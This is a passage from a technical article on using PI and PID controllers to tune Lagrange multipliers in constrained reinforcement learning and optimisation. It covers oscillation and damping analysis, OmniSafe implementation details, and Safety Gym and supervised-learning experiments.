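so the coefficients always add up to 1. OmniSafe applies the same division in its PPO algorithm with a learned multiplier.

Because of the division, a fixed change in the weight also has less effect as the weight grows. Moving λ from 0 to 1 raises the cost coefficient from 0 to 50%, but moving λ from 9 to 10 raises it only from 90% to about 91%. In the table, PI control halves the weight from 9 to 4.5, but the cost coefficient only falls from 90% to 82%. The gains in the table are so high that PI control makes little practical difference once the objective is rescaled. With gains that kept the weight around 1, halving it would lower the coefficient from 50% to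 33%. Stooke and colleagues suggest letting the controller set u directly, but they did not test this.

The right weight also depends on the units of reward, and so do the gains. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \nabla J \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert}$$

so that reward and cost pull equally hard on the policy at λ = 1, whatever their units. They tested this on a simple navigation task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the ratio, tenfold rewards had the same effect as dividing the gains by ten. With it, the learning curves were nearly identical across all three scales. The ratio also makes 1 a natural starting value for the weight. However, λ can no longer be read as the price of the constraint, because the effective weight is now λρ, and ρ changes during training.

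### Separate value estimates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, called a critic or value estimator, to predict the total reward from each situation. The policy learns from the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted.

The simplest way to add a cost is to treat reward minus λ times cost as a single reward and train one critic on it. This works badly when λ moves quickly. Suppose the expected reward is 20 and the expected cost is 10. At λ = 1 the critic should predict 10, and at λ = 3 it should predict −10. A critic trained at the old weight would be wrong by 20, even though the robot's behaviour has not changed. Stooke and colleagues therefore train one critic for reward and another for cost. The predictions of 20 and 10 remain correct whatever the weight is, and the weight comes in only when the code combines the two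 advantages. OmniSafe computes the combined advantage as

$$\frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}$$

where A_R and A_C are the advantages for reward and cost.

### The order of updates

OmniSafe's code updates the weight before the policy. If a batch averages a cost of 40 against a limit of 25, the policy update on that batch already uses the higher weight. Updating the policy first would delay the correction by one batch. OmniSafe's guide, *Lagrangian Methods*, describes the weight update as coming after the policy updates, but its code example updates the weight first.

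Sohrabi and colleagues also recommend updating the weight first, then the model. They cite proofs that alternating updates converge better than updating both at once from their old values. On one class of simple test problems, alternating updates keep the values bounded, while simultaneous updates diverge. Updating the weight first adds no work here, because the run has already measured the cost.

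### Smoothing and start-up

The proportional and derivative terms pass the noise in each batch straight to the weight. Stooke and colleagues smooth both with an exponential moving average, which for the proportional term is

$$\bar e_k = 0.95\,\bar e_{k-1} + 0.05\,e_k$$

This smoothing averages the cost over roughly the last 20 updates. The derivative term uses a smoothing factor of 0.9 and compares the smoothed cost with its value 15 updates earlier, because the difference between neighbouring batches would be mostly noise. The integral term is not smoothed, but a single batch has little effect on it anyway when K_I is small.

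Smoothing delays the quick reaction that the proportional term is supposed to provide. If the smoothed error starts at zero, as it does in OmniSafe, the PI row of the table becomes 3.3, 5.5, 6.6, 6.5 and 6.0, which is almost the same as the integral row. A delay of 20 updates does little harm if the cost takes hundreds of updates to rise and fall, but in a short run it can cancel most of the benefit of PI control.

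OmniSafe's derivative term also has a longer version of the first-step jump. The smoothed cost starts at zero, and the code compares every new value with zero until it has collected enough history. With a smoothing factor of 0.95 and a delay of 10 updates, a constant cost of 40 makes the derivative climb to about 16 by the tenth update, and it is still near 10 at the twentieth. Starting the average at the first measured cost and filling the history with the same value would remove this error.

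OmniSafe multiplies each error by K_I before adding it to the running total, while Stooke and colleagues multiply the total afterwards. The results differ only if K_I changes during a run. If the errors add up to 12 and K_I then drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the integral part of the weight falls at once from 6 to 3 in Stooke and colleagues' version but stays at 6 in OmniSafe.

The other detail is an error in OmniSafe's reference page, which gives a formula that adds all three PID terms to the previous weight. The code calculates the weight from the three terms alone at each update, as Stooke and colleagues do. With a learning rate of 1 and the PI gains from the table, the documented formula would give weights of 9, 18, 26, 32 and 36.5. The weight would keep rising even after the cost had fallen below the set point, because the formula accumulates errors that the integral term has already accumulated.

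### Keeping the weight positive

OmniSafe keeps the weight on an upper limit from going negative by projection, which replaces any negative result with zero. The alternative is to write λ = exp(z) and let the controller adjust z, which can be any number. The multiplicative rule does approximately this, because it adds errors to the logarithm of the weight.

Projection suits a limit that the policy may stay under without any penalty. In that case the correct weight is exactly zero, and projection reaches it. An exponential rule only approaches zero, and the weight then takes a long time to recover. At 2% per update, going from 0.001 back to 1 takes about 350 updates, while an additive rule can leave zero in a single step. The exponential rule also can't start at zero, because it updates the weight by multiplying it.

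The exponential form is better when nobody knows the weight's right order of magnitude. An additive step of 0.01 is tiny for a weight of 100 and very large for a weight of 0.001, but a 2% step is reasonable for both. If an exact target may need a negative weight, the engineer can use an additive rule without a floor, because the exponential form and an additive rule with a floor at zero both keep the weight from going negative.

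### Integral and PI control in full training runs

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared OmniSafe's integral and PI rules on eight simulated robot tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten runs per setting. Neither rule was consistently better. With integral control, the average cost at the end of training exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 settings, by less than 3 each time. With PI control, it exceeded the limit in 7 settings, and in one of them it was 27.5 against a limit of 10.

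This is weak evidence against PI control because the gains were very different. The integral rule had a gain of 0.035, while the PI rule had K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. According to the formulas, a cost that stays 10 over the limit raises the weight by 0.35 per update under the integral rule and by 0.001 under the PI rule, whose proportional term adds at most another 0.001 in total. At that rate, the weight under PI control would have needed about 1,000 of the run's 1,750 updates to rise from its starting value of 1 to 2. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one set of PID gains. The overruns probably happened because the controller was too slow for the length of the run, which a higher K_I might have fixed.

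## Why the loop oscillates and what damps it

Suppose a model has a single parameter, x, and its loss is ½(x − 10)², so training on the loss alone takes x to 10. The measured quantity is x itself and the set point is 4. A weight λ multiplies the error, and training minimises

$$\tfrac12 (x-10)^2 + \lambda\,(x-4)$$

For any fixed weight λ, the minimum is at x = 10 − λ, so a weight of 6 holds x at exactly 4. An integral controller that starts with x at 10 and λ at zero has to reach that weight by adding up errors. With a gain of K_I = 4, x eventually settles at 4, but first it falls to about 1.33, climbs to 5.18, drops to 3.47, and so on. This example has no noise and a very simple loss, so the oscillation must come from the loop itself.

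### From two equations to an oscillator

Platt and Barr explained the effect by treating training as continuous in time. Write f for the loss, g for the error, and a dot for a rate of change:

$$\dot x = -f'(x) - \lambda\, g'(x)$$

$$\dot\lambda = K_I\, g(x)$$

The first equation is gradient descent on the weighted objective, and the second is integral control. (Platt and Barr multiply the constraint by a constant where this version has a gain.) If λ also followed gradient descent, it would fall whenever the error was positive and move away from the solution, so Platt and Barr reversed the sign of its update.

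Differentiating the first equation with respect to time and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot x + A\,\dot x + K_I\, g(x)\, g'(x) = 0, \qquad A = f''(x) + \lambda\, g''(x)$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls x towards the set point more strongly as K_I grows. The middle term is the friction, and its strength A is the curvature of the weighted objective, because on a curved objective the gradient opposes x more strongly the further x moves from the minimum.

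The first term is inertia, which comes from λ. Plain gradient descent has no inertia and stops as soon as the gradient is zero. Here, when the error reaches zero, λ still holds the sum of all past errors, so it keeps pushing x past the set point.

Platt and Barr prove convergence with an energy argument. In the one-parameter case, the energy is

$$E = \tfrac12 \dot x^2 + \tfrac12 K_I\, g(x)^2, \qquad \dot E = -A\,\dot x^2$$

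If A is positive, the energy decreases until x stops moving and the error is zero. With many parameters, A becomes a matrix of second derivatives, and the argument holds only if this matrix is positive definite, meaning the weighted objective curves upwards in every direction.

In the example A is 1, so the equation is ẍ + ẋ + K_I(x − 4) = 0. Its behaviour depends on the damping ratio,

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{K_I}}$$

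A loop with a damping ratio below 1 oscillates. At exactly 1 it is critically damped, meaning it settles as fast as it can without oscillating, and above 1 it settles more slowly. With K_I = 4 the ratio is 0.25, and each swing is 44% as large as the one before. Plain integral control reaches critical damping at K_I = 0.25. Starting from x = 10, the parameter then never passes 4, but it takes about 8 time units to get within 0.5 of it. At K_I = 4 it takes about 5, including the time for the swings to shrink to within that range.

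One time unit here is the time x takes to cover 63% of the distance to its new optimum after the weight changes. If a real policy takes 100 updates to do that, one time unit is 100 updates. K_I = 4 then means adding 0.04 times the error to the weight at each update, and K_I = 0.25 means adding 0.0025 times the error.

Once the loop oscillates, raising K_I further makes the oscillations faster but doesn't change the friction, so the swings still take about 1.4 time units to halve. Platt and Barr describe a slightly worse effect in general. As they scale up the constraint, the state starts to oscillate around it, and then the oscillations speed up and convergence takes longer.

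### Why the weight lags by a quarter of a cycle

Under integral control, λ rises as long as x is above 4, however close x gets to 4, so λ peaks when x crosses 4. At K_I = 4 this happens after 0.94 time units, with λ at 13.5, more than twice the value needed. When x reaches its lowest point, λ has fallen only to 8.7.

In a steady oscillation, if the error follows a cosine, its running total follows a sine, which peaks a quarter of a cycle later. While the oscillation is dying out, the lag is slightly longer, 0.29 of a cycle in this case. Stooke and colleagues found the quarter-cycle (90-degree) shift between the cost and the weight in one of their robot runs and describe it as characteristic of badly tuned integral control. An engineer can check for it by plotting the two curves from any training log. If the weight peaks roughly where the measured quantity crosses the set point, the integral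 term is probably driving the oscillation.

### Friction from the proportional term

PI control adds K_P times the present error to the weight. The rate of change of the weight therefore gains a term K_P ġ, and since ġ = g′(x)ẋ, the oscillator becomes

$$\ddot x + \big(A + K_P\, g'(x)^2\big)\,\dot x + K_I\, g(x)\, g'(x) = 0$$

The new term multiplies the velocity, so it acts as friction. Its coefficient can't be negative unless K_P is, because g′ is squared. Stooke and colleagues derived the same result for many parameters, where the square becomes a matrix that can add friction but never remove it. The matrix acts only along directions in which the error changes, which are the ones that matter for overshoot.

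In the example, the damping ratio is now

$$\zeta = \frac{1 + K_P}{2\sqrt{K_I}}$$

With K_I = 4, a proportional gain of K_P = 3 brings the damping ratio to 1, and x falls no lower than 3.85. A critically damped loop should not oscillate, but x still falls below 4 once because the run starts with an error of 6. The proportional term turns this error into a starting weight of 18, which pushes x down quickly. After that, x returns to 4 and stays there. With K_P = 4, x would not fall below 4.

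Sohrabi and colleagues work out these regimes for a one-parameter problem with a general curvature and slope. In the example's units, critical damping needs K_P = 2√K_I − 1, and the loop is overdamped above that value. At K_P = 10, x drops almost immediately to about 4.4 and then changes slowly. It takes 3.4 time units to come within 0.1 of the set point, compared with 2.1 at K_P = 3. Negative values of K_P reduce the damping, which is in effect what ordinary momentum on the multiplier does. When K_P is below −1, the oscillations grow.

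The proportional term is useful mainly because it makes a large K_I usable. A small K_I avoids oscillation without a proportional term, but it corrects disturbances slowly. Suppose x has settled at 4, and then the model finds a better way to earn reward, which moves the minimum of the loss from 10 to 12. With K_I = 0.25, x rises 1.47 above the set point before the weight catches up. With K_I = 4, it rises only 0.71 but then oscillates. With K_I = 4 and K_P = 3, it rises 0.37 and settles.

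### The same friction from a squared penalty

Platt and Barr had another source of friction. They added the squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian, (c/2)g², to the weighted objective. The gradient of this penalty is c·g·g′, so the parameters move exactly as if the weight were

$$\lambda + c\, g(x)$$

This is an accumulated error plus a multiple of the present error, which is PI control with K_P = c.

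The penalty was necessary for a decoding task in which a network had to find the permutation matrix (one 1 in each row and column, zeros elsewhere) closest to a noisy signal. The loss was linear, so it had no curvature to damp the oscillation, and the basic method kept oscillating. A penalty of c = 0.2 stopped the oscillation in both a 5 × 5 and a 20 × 20 network, and any value from 0.02 to 2.0 worked.

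Without the accumulated part, the penalty is purely proportional control and leaves a steady-state error. In the example, c = 3 alone leaves x at 5.5, and getting within 0.1 of the set point would take c = 59.

Stooke and colleagues noticed the similarity but thought that PI control had an advantage because the penalty adds a term to the friction, c·g·g″, which can be negative. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, show that for exact targets, both methods take the parameters through the same sequence of values if K_P equals c and the starting weights match. PI control has the extra term too, inside A, where the λ that multiplies g″ already includes K_P times the error. It still has a practical advantage because it leaves the training loss alone and changes only the number that multiplies the constraint.

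The equivalence is weaker for upper limits. The augmented Lagrangian method applies the floor at zero twice per update, while PI control applies it once, so the two methods can take different paths. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that they can still settle at the same points.

This matters because the augmented Lagrangian has decades of theory behind it, while PI control had very little. Under standard regularity conditions, with a large enough K_P and small enough step sizes, the loop can settle at any strict local solution of the constrained problem and nowhere else. Above some finite K_P, the loop also doesn't oscillate near the solution.

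Integral control alone cannot stabilise the earlier task of minimising cos(x) when sin(x) must stay at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where the curvature A is −1.15, so the friction is negative and any small deviation grows, whatever K_I is. The proportional term adds 0.75 K_P to the friction. Once K_P exceeds 1.54, the total friction is positive and the loop can settle at the solution.

In a real problem, nobody can compute that threshold in advance, because it depends on the curvature at a solution that training has not yet found. A very large K_P is not a safe default either, since Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that it makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that some parts of the error decay far faster than others. With K_I = 4 and K_P = 100, one part of the error in the example decays at a rate of about 101 per time unit and the other at 0.04. Training would need steps shorter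 than about 0.02 time units to keep the fast part stable, and the slow part would then take more than 1,000 steps to shrink by 63%. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest borrowing the schedules that optimisers use for c, which typically raise c when violations are not shrinking quickly enough.

The equivalence also requires one gradient step on the parameters for each update of the weight. If the run takes several, only the first step matches. The later ones minimise the ordinary weighted objective with the weight held fixed, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly then. They say their analysis gives a rigorous basis for the damping that Stooke and colleagues observed in reinforcement learning. That claim seems a little strong, because those robot runs used PPO, which normally takes several gradient steps on each batch. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien's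 own experiments check the mathematics on small synthetic problems.

### Delay

So far we have assumed that the weight responds to x instantly. In training, the samples may come from an older version of the policy, a moving average may delay the measurement, and critics need time to learn the values of a changed policy. Each of these delays the correction, and a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the wrong direction.

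Oscillations grow when the total lag around the loop exceeds half a cycle. The integral term contributes a quarter of a cycle and the parameter's slow response adds more, so the delay must fit into the remainder. At K_I = 4, with no proportional term, the critical oscillation has a period of 3.34 time units. The parameter lags by 0.17 of a cycle, which leaves 0.08 of a cycle, or 0.26 time units, for the delay. At K_I = 0.25, the period is about 26 time units and the parameter lags by only 0.04 of a cycle, so the delay can be as long as about 5.5 time units. For a policy with a time unit of 100 updates, these limits are about 26 and 550 updates.

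The next table compares five settings under a disturbance that shifts the loss from 10 to 12. Only the last column involves delay.

| K_I | K_P | Damping ratio | Lowest x, starting from 10 | Rise above 4 after the disturbance | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.47 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.85 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.85 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
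| 4 | 10 | 2.75 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Of the five settings, K_P = 10 tolerates the least delay, less even than plain integral control at the same K_I, although it appears to suppress disturbances best when there is no delay. A moderate proportional gain helps because it reacts before the integral term does, but a large one reacts so strongly to old measurements that it causes oscillations. The damping ratio does not show this, so an engineer who sees oscillations in a run with a long delay can make them worse by raising K_P.

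Smoothing the proportional term, as Stooke and colleagues do, delays its damping but doesn't slow the integral term. Sohrabi and colleagues tried this on a two-variable problem with no noise, so the smoothing added delay without any benefit. The run oscillated with K_I = 0.01, K_P = 10 and a smoothing factor of 0.95.

### Why convergence proofs slow the weight down

One way to rule out oscillation is to make the weight so slow that the policy has always caught up with it. In the example, x then stays close to 10 − λ, its optimum for the current weight. The error is about 6 − λ, and the weight obeys

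$$\dot\lambda = K_I\,(6 - \lambda)$$

This equation has no inertia, so λ rises smoothly to 6 without overshooting. In a proof, the same assumption makes each weight update a step downhill on D(λ), which is defined by the best policy for each weight. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy.

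The cost of a slow weight is easy to calculate. Once the loop has settled, the error is zero and the running total has to supply the whole weight of 6. The total error over the run, with time spent below the set point counting as negative, is therefore

$$\int (x - 4)\, dt = \frac{6}{K_I}$$

This comes to 1.5 at K_I = 4, 24 at K_I = 0.25 and 600 at K_I = 0.01. In the last case, x takes about 250 time units to come within 0.5 of the set point. Adding a proportional term does not change the total, but it allows a larger K_I without the swings. A good initial weight reduces the total because the controller has to accumulate only the remainder. At K_I = 0.25, starting from λ = 5 instead of zero reduces the total from 24 to 4.

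If x were a robot's collision rate, most of that total would be real collisions. A proof that the final policy meets the limit does not bound the harm done during training, which matters much more when the robot learns in a real building than in a simulator.

Many algorithms already have two time scales, because the critic must learn faster than the policy that relies on it. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) say in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* that adding a third, for a multiplier that adapts more slowly than the policy, makes the problem difficult to optimise in practice. If each had to be ten times slower than the one before, and the critic adapted in 100 updates, the policy would take 1,000 and the multiplier 10,000.

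Their alternative estimates the cost so far and the cost still to come at each state, and adjusts any action that would take the total over the limit. It has no slowly accumulating weight. In theory, a policy that starts within the limit stays within it if each update is small enough. But they started from random policies, some of which exceeded the limit early in training, and in one task some runs never recovered.

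### What the linear picture leaves out

The example has constant curvature, exact measurements and plain gradient descent. Real training has none of these, so the formulas are better for predicting which way a change in gain will push the loop than for calculating the gains.

In some problems, noise limits K_P well before delay or ill-conditioning does. Sohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier on census data whose rate of positive predictions had to be equal across ten groups defined by race and sex. Without smoothing, larger values of K_P gave noisier weights and unstable training. With a smoothing factor of 0.99, PI control reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89% for plain integral control, and both ended with a largest violation of around 1.7%. Smoothing was therefore necessary here, although it would be harmful in a noise-free problem. PI control helped even though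 the weights were updated only once per pass through the data, or about every 59 model steps, which is well outside the conditions for equivalence with the augmented Lagrangian.

In a non-convex problem, A varies with the parameters and the weight, so a loop can be well damped in one part of training and have negative friction in another. The guarantees that PI control inherits for non-convex problems are local. They apply once training is near a solution, but they don't ensure that training will reach one.

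The floor at zero can reduce the oscillation. In the example with K_I = 16 and no proportional term, λ would fall to about −7 on the first rebound without the floor and pull x back up to 6.72. With the floor, λ stops at zero, the loss alone moves x back, and the next peak is only 5.25. However, while λ is at zero, the controller has no influence and the oscillator equation does not apply.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam break the link between gradient size and how fast the parameters change. For example, doubling a weight that already dominates the objective may hardly change how fast the policy moves. Adam also averages recent gradients, which adds lag. The equivalence for exact targets still holds with Adam, because PI control and the augmented Lagrangian give it identical gradients. But the damping ratio no longer applies, so engineers have to find the gains by experiment.

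## Tuning the controller: results from constrained reinforcement learning

The damping formulas show which way a change in gain pushes the loop, but engineers still have to find the gains for a real policy by trial. A reasonable order is:

1. Scale the reward and cost gradients to the same size, so that a gain means roughly the same thing in every task.
2. Set K_P and K_D to zero and try values of K_I a factor of ten apart.
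3. Add a K_P large enough to have a visible effect, and repeat the sweep of K_I.
4. Smooth the proportional term if the weight is noisy, and add a derivative term if the cost still overshoots.
5. Repeat the best setting with several random seeds and at another cost limit.

The evidence is best for the two sweeps, and most of it comes from the experiments that introduced PID control of multipliers.

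### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot crosses an open floor full of hazards. Whenever the robot reaches its goal, a new goal appears elsewhere, and the episode ends after 1,000 steps. They tested a range of controller gains on four tasks. The digit in each task's name is the difficulty level, which sets the number and type of hazards.

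| Task | Robot | Cost limit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Point, the simplest robot | 25 |
| CarButton1 | Car | 50 |
| DoggoGoal2 | Doggo, with four legs and 12 joints | 50 |
| DoggoButton1 | Doggo | 200 |

PPO without a constraint far exceeded all of these limits, so the controller had to change the agent's behavior substantially to meet them. The controller updated the weight once per batch of about 13,300 steps, or about 3,000 times in a run of 40 million steps.

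They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. To score a run, they added up the violations over all updates:

$$V = \sum_k \max(0,\; J_{C,k} - d)$$

With a limit of 50, batches that average 60, 40 and 55 give V = 10 + 0 + 5 = 15. The batch below the limit does not offset the other two, so a loop that swings around the limit scores badly even if its average equals the limit.

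There is a simple lower bound on V. The running total in the controller can grow only by the size of a violation, so if the weight starts at zero and settles at λ*, then

$$V \ge \frac{\lambda^*}{K_I}$$

For a weight that has to settle at 1, V is at least 10,000 when K_I = 10⁻⁴, an average excess of more than 3 per episode over 3,000 updates. When K_I = 10⁻², the bound is only 100. An engineer who can guess the size of λ* can therefore rule out values of K_I that are too small before training.

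### Choosing the integral gain

On DoggoGoal2, integral control with a small K_I produced large, slow swings in cost. As K_I increased, the swings became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared, but the robot earned less reward.

The one-parameter example in the previous section predicts only part of this. There, a larger K_I also limits how far a disturbance can push the measured quantity, but the oscillation never disappears. In training it seems to disappear, probably because the weight starts to behave like an on/off switch that reverses too quickly for the policy to follow.

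The runs on DoggoButton1 support this explanation. With K_I = 0.1, cost stayed close to the limit, but its share of the objective, λ/(1 + λ), kept jumping between its extremes over the first 500 updates. At this setting, an error of 10 adds 1 to the weight in a single update, enough to raise cost from 0 to 50% of the objective. At K_I = 0.001, the same error would have to persist for 100 updates to have that effect. Stooke and colleagues attribute the lower reward to these jumps, since a policy trained only on cost in one update and only on reward in the next learns neither well.

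So the sweep should record the weight as well as the cost. A flat cost curve can come from a well-damped loop or from a weight that swings between extremes, and only a plot of the unsmoothed weight shows which one it is.

### Adding the proportional gain

With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation on DoggoGoal2 shrank to noise level at every K_I above 10⁻⁴, and reward stayed fairly high at every K_I below 10⁻¹. The usable range of K_I therefore spans about three orders of magnitude. On DoggoButton1 at K_I = 0.001, PI control damped most of the cost oscillation while the weight stayed fairly steady, so the robot could keep learning about reward at every update.

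The summed violations improved on all four tasks for K_I below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and K_P made little difference. PI control also reached combinations of high reward and low violation that integral control did not reach at any K_I in the sweep. The comparison is fair because both controllers used the same sweep of K_I. It is less clear how much the controller contributed to the claimed new state of the art on the benchmark, because the policy network also had a memory component and differed from the networks in earlier results.

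The evidence that the gains transfer is encouraging but limited. The same two values of K_P helped three different robots at limits from 25 to 200, and on DoggoButton1 a single setting (K_I = 0.01, K_P = 1) damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. But Stooke and colleagues tuned by hand on the tasks they reported, with only four runs per setting. They also scaled the cost by 1/10, so anyone who copies the gains should check the units of the cost their controller receives.

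Sohrabi and colleagues recommend starting with a K_P large enough to change the training visibly, then trying a grid of K_I values around a step size that works for integral control. Setting K_P first makes the search for K_I easier, because more values of K_I work when K_P is larger. If the loop has a long delay, the initial K_P should be smaller.

### When the derivative term helps

On DoggoButton1, adding a derivative term removed the overshoot from both integral and PI control. It also slowed the cost's rise while it was still below the limit, which helps if someone monitoring the system may need to step in. Stooke and colleagues also tested raising the limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With derivative control, the cost climbed towards the new limit more gradually and overshot it less.

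This is a little surprising, because their own analysis shows that a derivative term weakens the friction. In the one-parameter example, the oscillator equation becomes

$$(1 + K_D)\,\ddot x + (1 + K_P)\,\dot x + K_I\,(x - 4) = 0$$

so K_D adds inertia. With K_I = 4 and K_P = 3, raising K_D from 0 to 3 lowers the damping ratio from 1 to 0.5. But inertia also makes x harder to push. When the minimum of the loss moves from 10 to 12, x now rises only 0.27 above the set point instead of 0.37.

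The extra inertia would normally make x swing below the set point on the way back. Stooke and colleagues' rule avoids this by setting the derivative to zero whenever the cost is falling. Once x has peaked, the inertia returns to its old value, the loop is critically damped again, and x settles at 4 without passing it. The one-sided derivative therefore gives the smaller rise without the later swing, at least in this noise-free example.

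A one-sided derivative raises the weight when noise increases the cost but does not lower it when noise decreases the cost, so on average noise pushes the weight up. Smoothing reduces this bias but does not remove it. The integral term can compensate by settling at a lower value, unless it has already reached zero.

### Putting reward and cost on one scale

Balancing the gradients made the learning curves on PointGoal1 nearly identical across reward scales of 0.1, 1 and 10. Without balancing, the run with tenfold rewards was so slow that its weight had not reached its final value when training ended. Stooke and colleagues saw similar results on DoggoGoal2.

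Another version compares the reward and cost gradients by their effect on behaviour. It computes how far, in KL divergence, the policy would move if it followed only the reward and how far if it followed only the cost, then scales the cost gradient by the ratio. This worked, but the curves were less uniform than with the simpler ratio of gradient sizes.

Gradient balancing should bring the right weight closer to 1, so that one set of gains suits many tasks. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), the four-task version of the eight-task comparison discussed earlier, provides a way to check this. For each task, Spoor and colleagues used gradient balancing to train policies at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds per weight, and found the weight at which the average cost crossed the limit.

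At a limit of 25, the best fixed weight was 0.73 on one navigation task (Push) and 4.33 on another (Button). Across all eight tasks and both limits, it ranged from 0.07 to 7.95. Balancing therefore removes the effect of units, but not the difference between a task where safety requires giving up little reward and one where it requires giving up a lot. The lower bound on V implies that, at the same K_I, a weight that has to rise from zero to 7.95 requires over 100 times as much accumulated violation as one that has to rise to 0.07.

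### Why momentum on the multiplier makes things worse

Engineers who find integral control too slow may be tempted to add momentum, which speeds up ordinary training by letting past gradients carry over into the current step. Standard (Polyak) momentum on the weight is

$$v_{k+1} = \beta v_k + \alpha e_k, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + v_{k+1}$$

where α is the step size and β is here the momentum coefficient, not a KL weight. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that this is a PI controller with a negative K_P whenever β is positive. Their controller, νPI, replaces the latest error in the proportional term with a moving average:

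$$\bar e_k = \nu\,\bar e_{k-1} + (1-\nu)\,e_k$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + K_I\, e_k + K_P\,(\bar e_k - \bar e_{k-1})$$

With ν = 0, this is ordinary PI control.

The proof for Polyak momentum is short. If ν = β and everything starts at zero, the momentum term v is α/(1 − β) times the moving average. Rearranging the definition of the average gives

$$\bar e_k = e_k - \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,(\bar e_k - \bar e_{k-1})$$

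and substituting this into the momentum update gives

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\, e_k - \frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}\,(\bar e_k - \bar e_{k-1})$$

Matching the terms with νPI gives K_I = α/(1 − β) and K_P = −αβ/(1 − β)². With α = 0.01 and the common choice β = 0.9, K_I is 0.1 and K_P is −0.9. Momentum therefore makes the integral term ten times as strong, while the negative proportional gain removes damping. In the Nesterov variant, the proportional gain is −αβ²/(1 − β)², or −0.81 here, which is only slightly less negative.

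When the cost is too high but falling, a negative K_P raises the weight faster than integral control would, just when the increase should slow down. Passing the multiplier to a standard optimiser such as Adam with its default settings can cause this problem, because those settings include momentum. Adam also rescales its steps, so the theorem does not apply to it exactly.

Negative momentum gives a positive K_P, and researchers have used it to stabilise other problems in which two sets of parameters pull against each other. But under the formulas, K_P is then −β/(1 − β) times K_I, so it is less than half of K_I for any β between −1 and 0, a limit that PI control doesn't have.

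### Tests where the right answer is known

In one test by Sohrabi and colleagues, the correct weights are, unusually, known. The test used a hard-margin support vector machine, which finds the straight boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. The classes were two easily separated species from the Iris flower dataset. Each training example adds one constraint with its own weight, and standard solvers can compute all the weights exactly.

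A grid search chose the settings for each method that brought it closest to the correct weights after 5,000 steps, so the baselines were not at a disadvantage. Every method that did not diverge classified all the examples correctly, but only PI control reached the correct weights. Integral control, positive and negative momentum, and Adam kept oscillating or stayed away from the solution. PI control needed a K_P of at least 1, and larger K_P values widened the range of K_I values that worked.

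Their sparsity test is closer to ordinary deep learning. A network that classifies small photographs could keep at most 30% of the parameters in each layer, and each layer's limit had its own weight. A negative violation in the table means the layer kept less than 30% of its parameters and lost capacity it could have kept.

| Rule for the weight | Test accuracy (%) | Lowest violation | Highest violation | Range |
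|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, β = 0.3 | 82.5 | −26.3 | −2.3 | 24.0 |
| Integral | 84.1 | −27.8 | −5.2 | 22.0 |
| Momentum, β = −0.3 | 83.4 | −27.1 | −6.7 | 20.6 |
| Momentum, β = −0.5 | 83.6 | −26.5 | −7.9 | 18.9 |
| Integral with restarts | 85.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| PI, K_P = 8 | 86.2 | −1.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The range shrinks steadily as the momentum goes from positive to negative, as the theorem suggests, but even β = −0.5 is far from PI control. The same K_P worked for every layer.

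The restart method is the strongest alternative. It sets the weight to zero as soon as the layer meets its limit, so the weight doesn't push the layer too far. Here it had the narrowest range, but it left some layers slightly over the limit and its test accuracy was 0.9 points lower. It works because training can compute a layer's density directly. With a noisy cost, a single lucky batch could reset the weight to zero while the policy was still unsafe.

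All methods in this table used the same step size, which isolates the effect of K_P. However, integral control might have overshot less with a step size tuned for it. The same caution applies to PI control's higher training accuracy in the previous section's fairness test, where integral and PI control shared a step size of 0.03.

In a separate sparsity test with one limit for the whole network, overshoot fell steadily as K_P rose, until the network remained too dense to meet the limit. An engineer can therefore find K_P by bisection, which takes fewer runs than a grid search.

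These are all supervised tasks, in which the training data do not depend on the model. But a robot's policy determines which situations the robot meets, so the noise and the cost change with the policy. The results support the theory of damping, but they can't show which gains a robot needs.

### Do the gains transfer?

Later tests in reinforcement learning are less favourable to PI control. Spoor and colleagues found no consistent winner, but they used a K_P of 0.0001, which is 2,500 to 10,000 times smaller than the values Stooke and colleagues used, so their comparison barely tests damping.

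The comparison shows more about how gains depend on units. The limits were 10 and 25 in the four navigation tasks, while the looser limit was 400 in the four velocity tasks, where a robot has to run without exceeding a set speed. An error of 10% of the limit is 1 when the limit is 10 and 40 when it is 400, so the same K_I moves the weight 40 times as fast at the higher limit. Gradient balancing does not help, because it rescales the effect of the weight and not the error that the controller receives. Dividing the error by the limit, as Ziegler and colleagues did for KL, would fix this.

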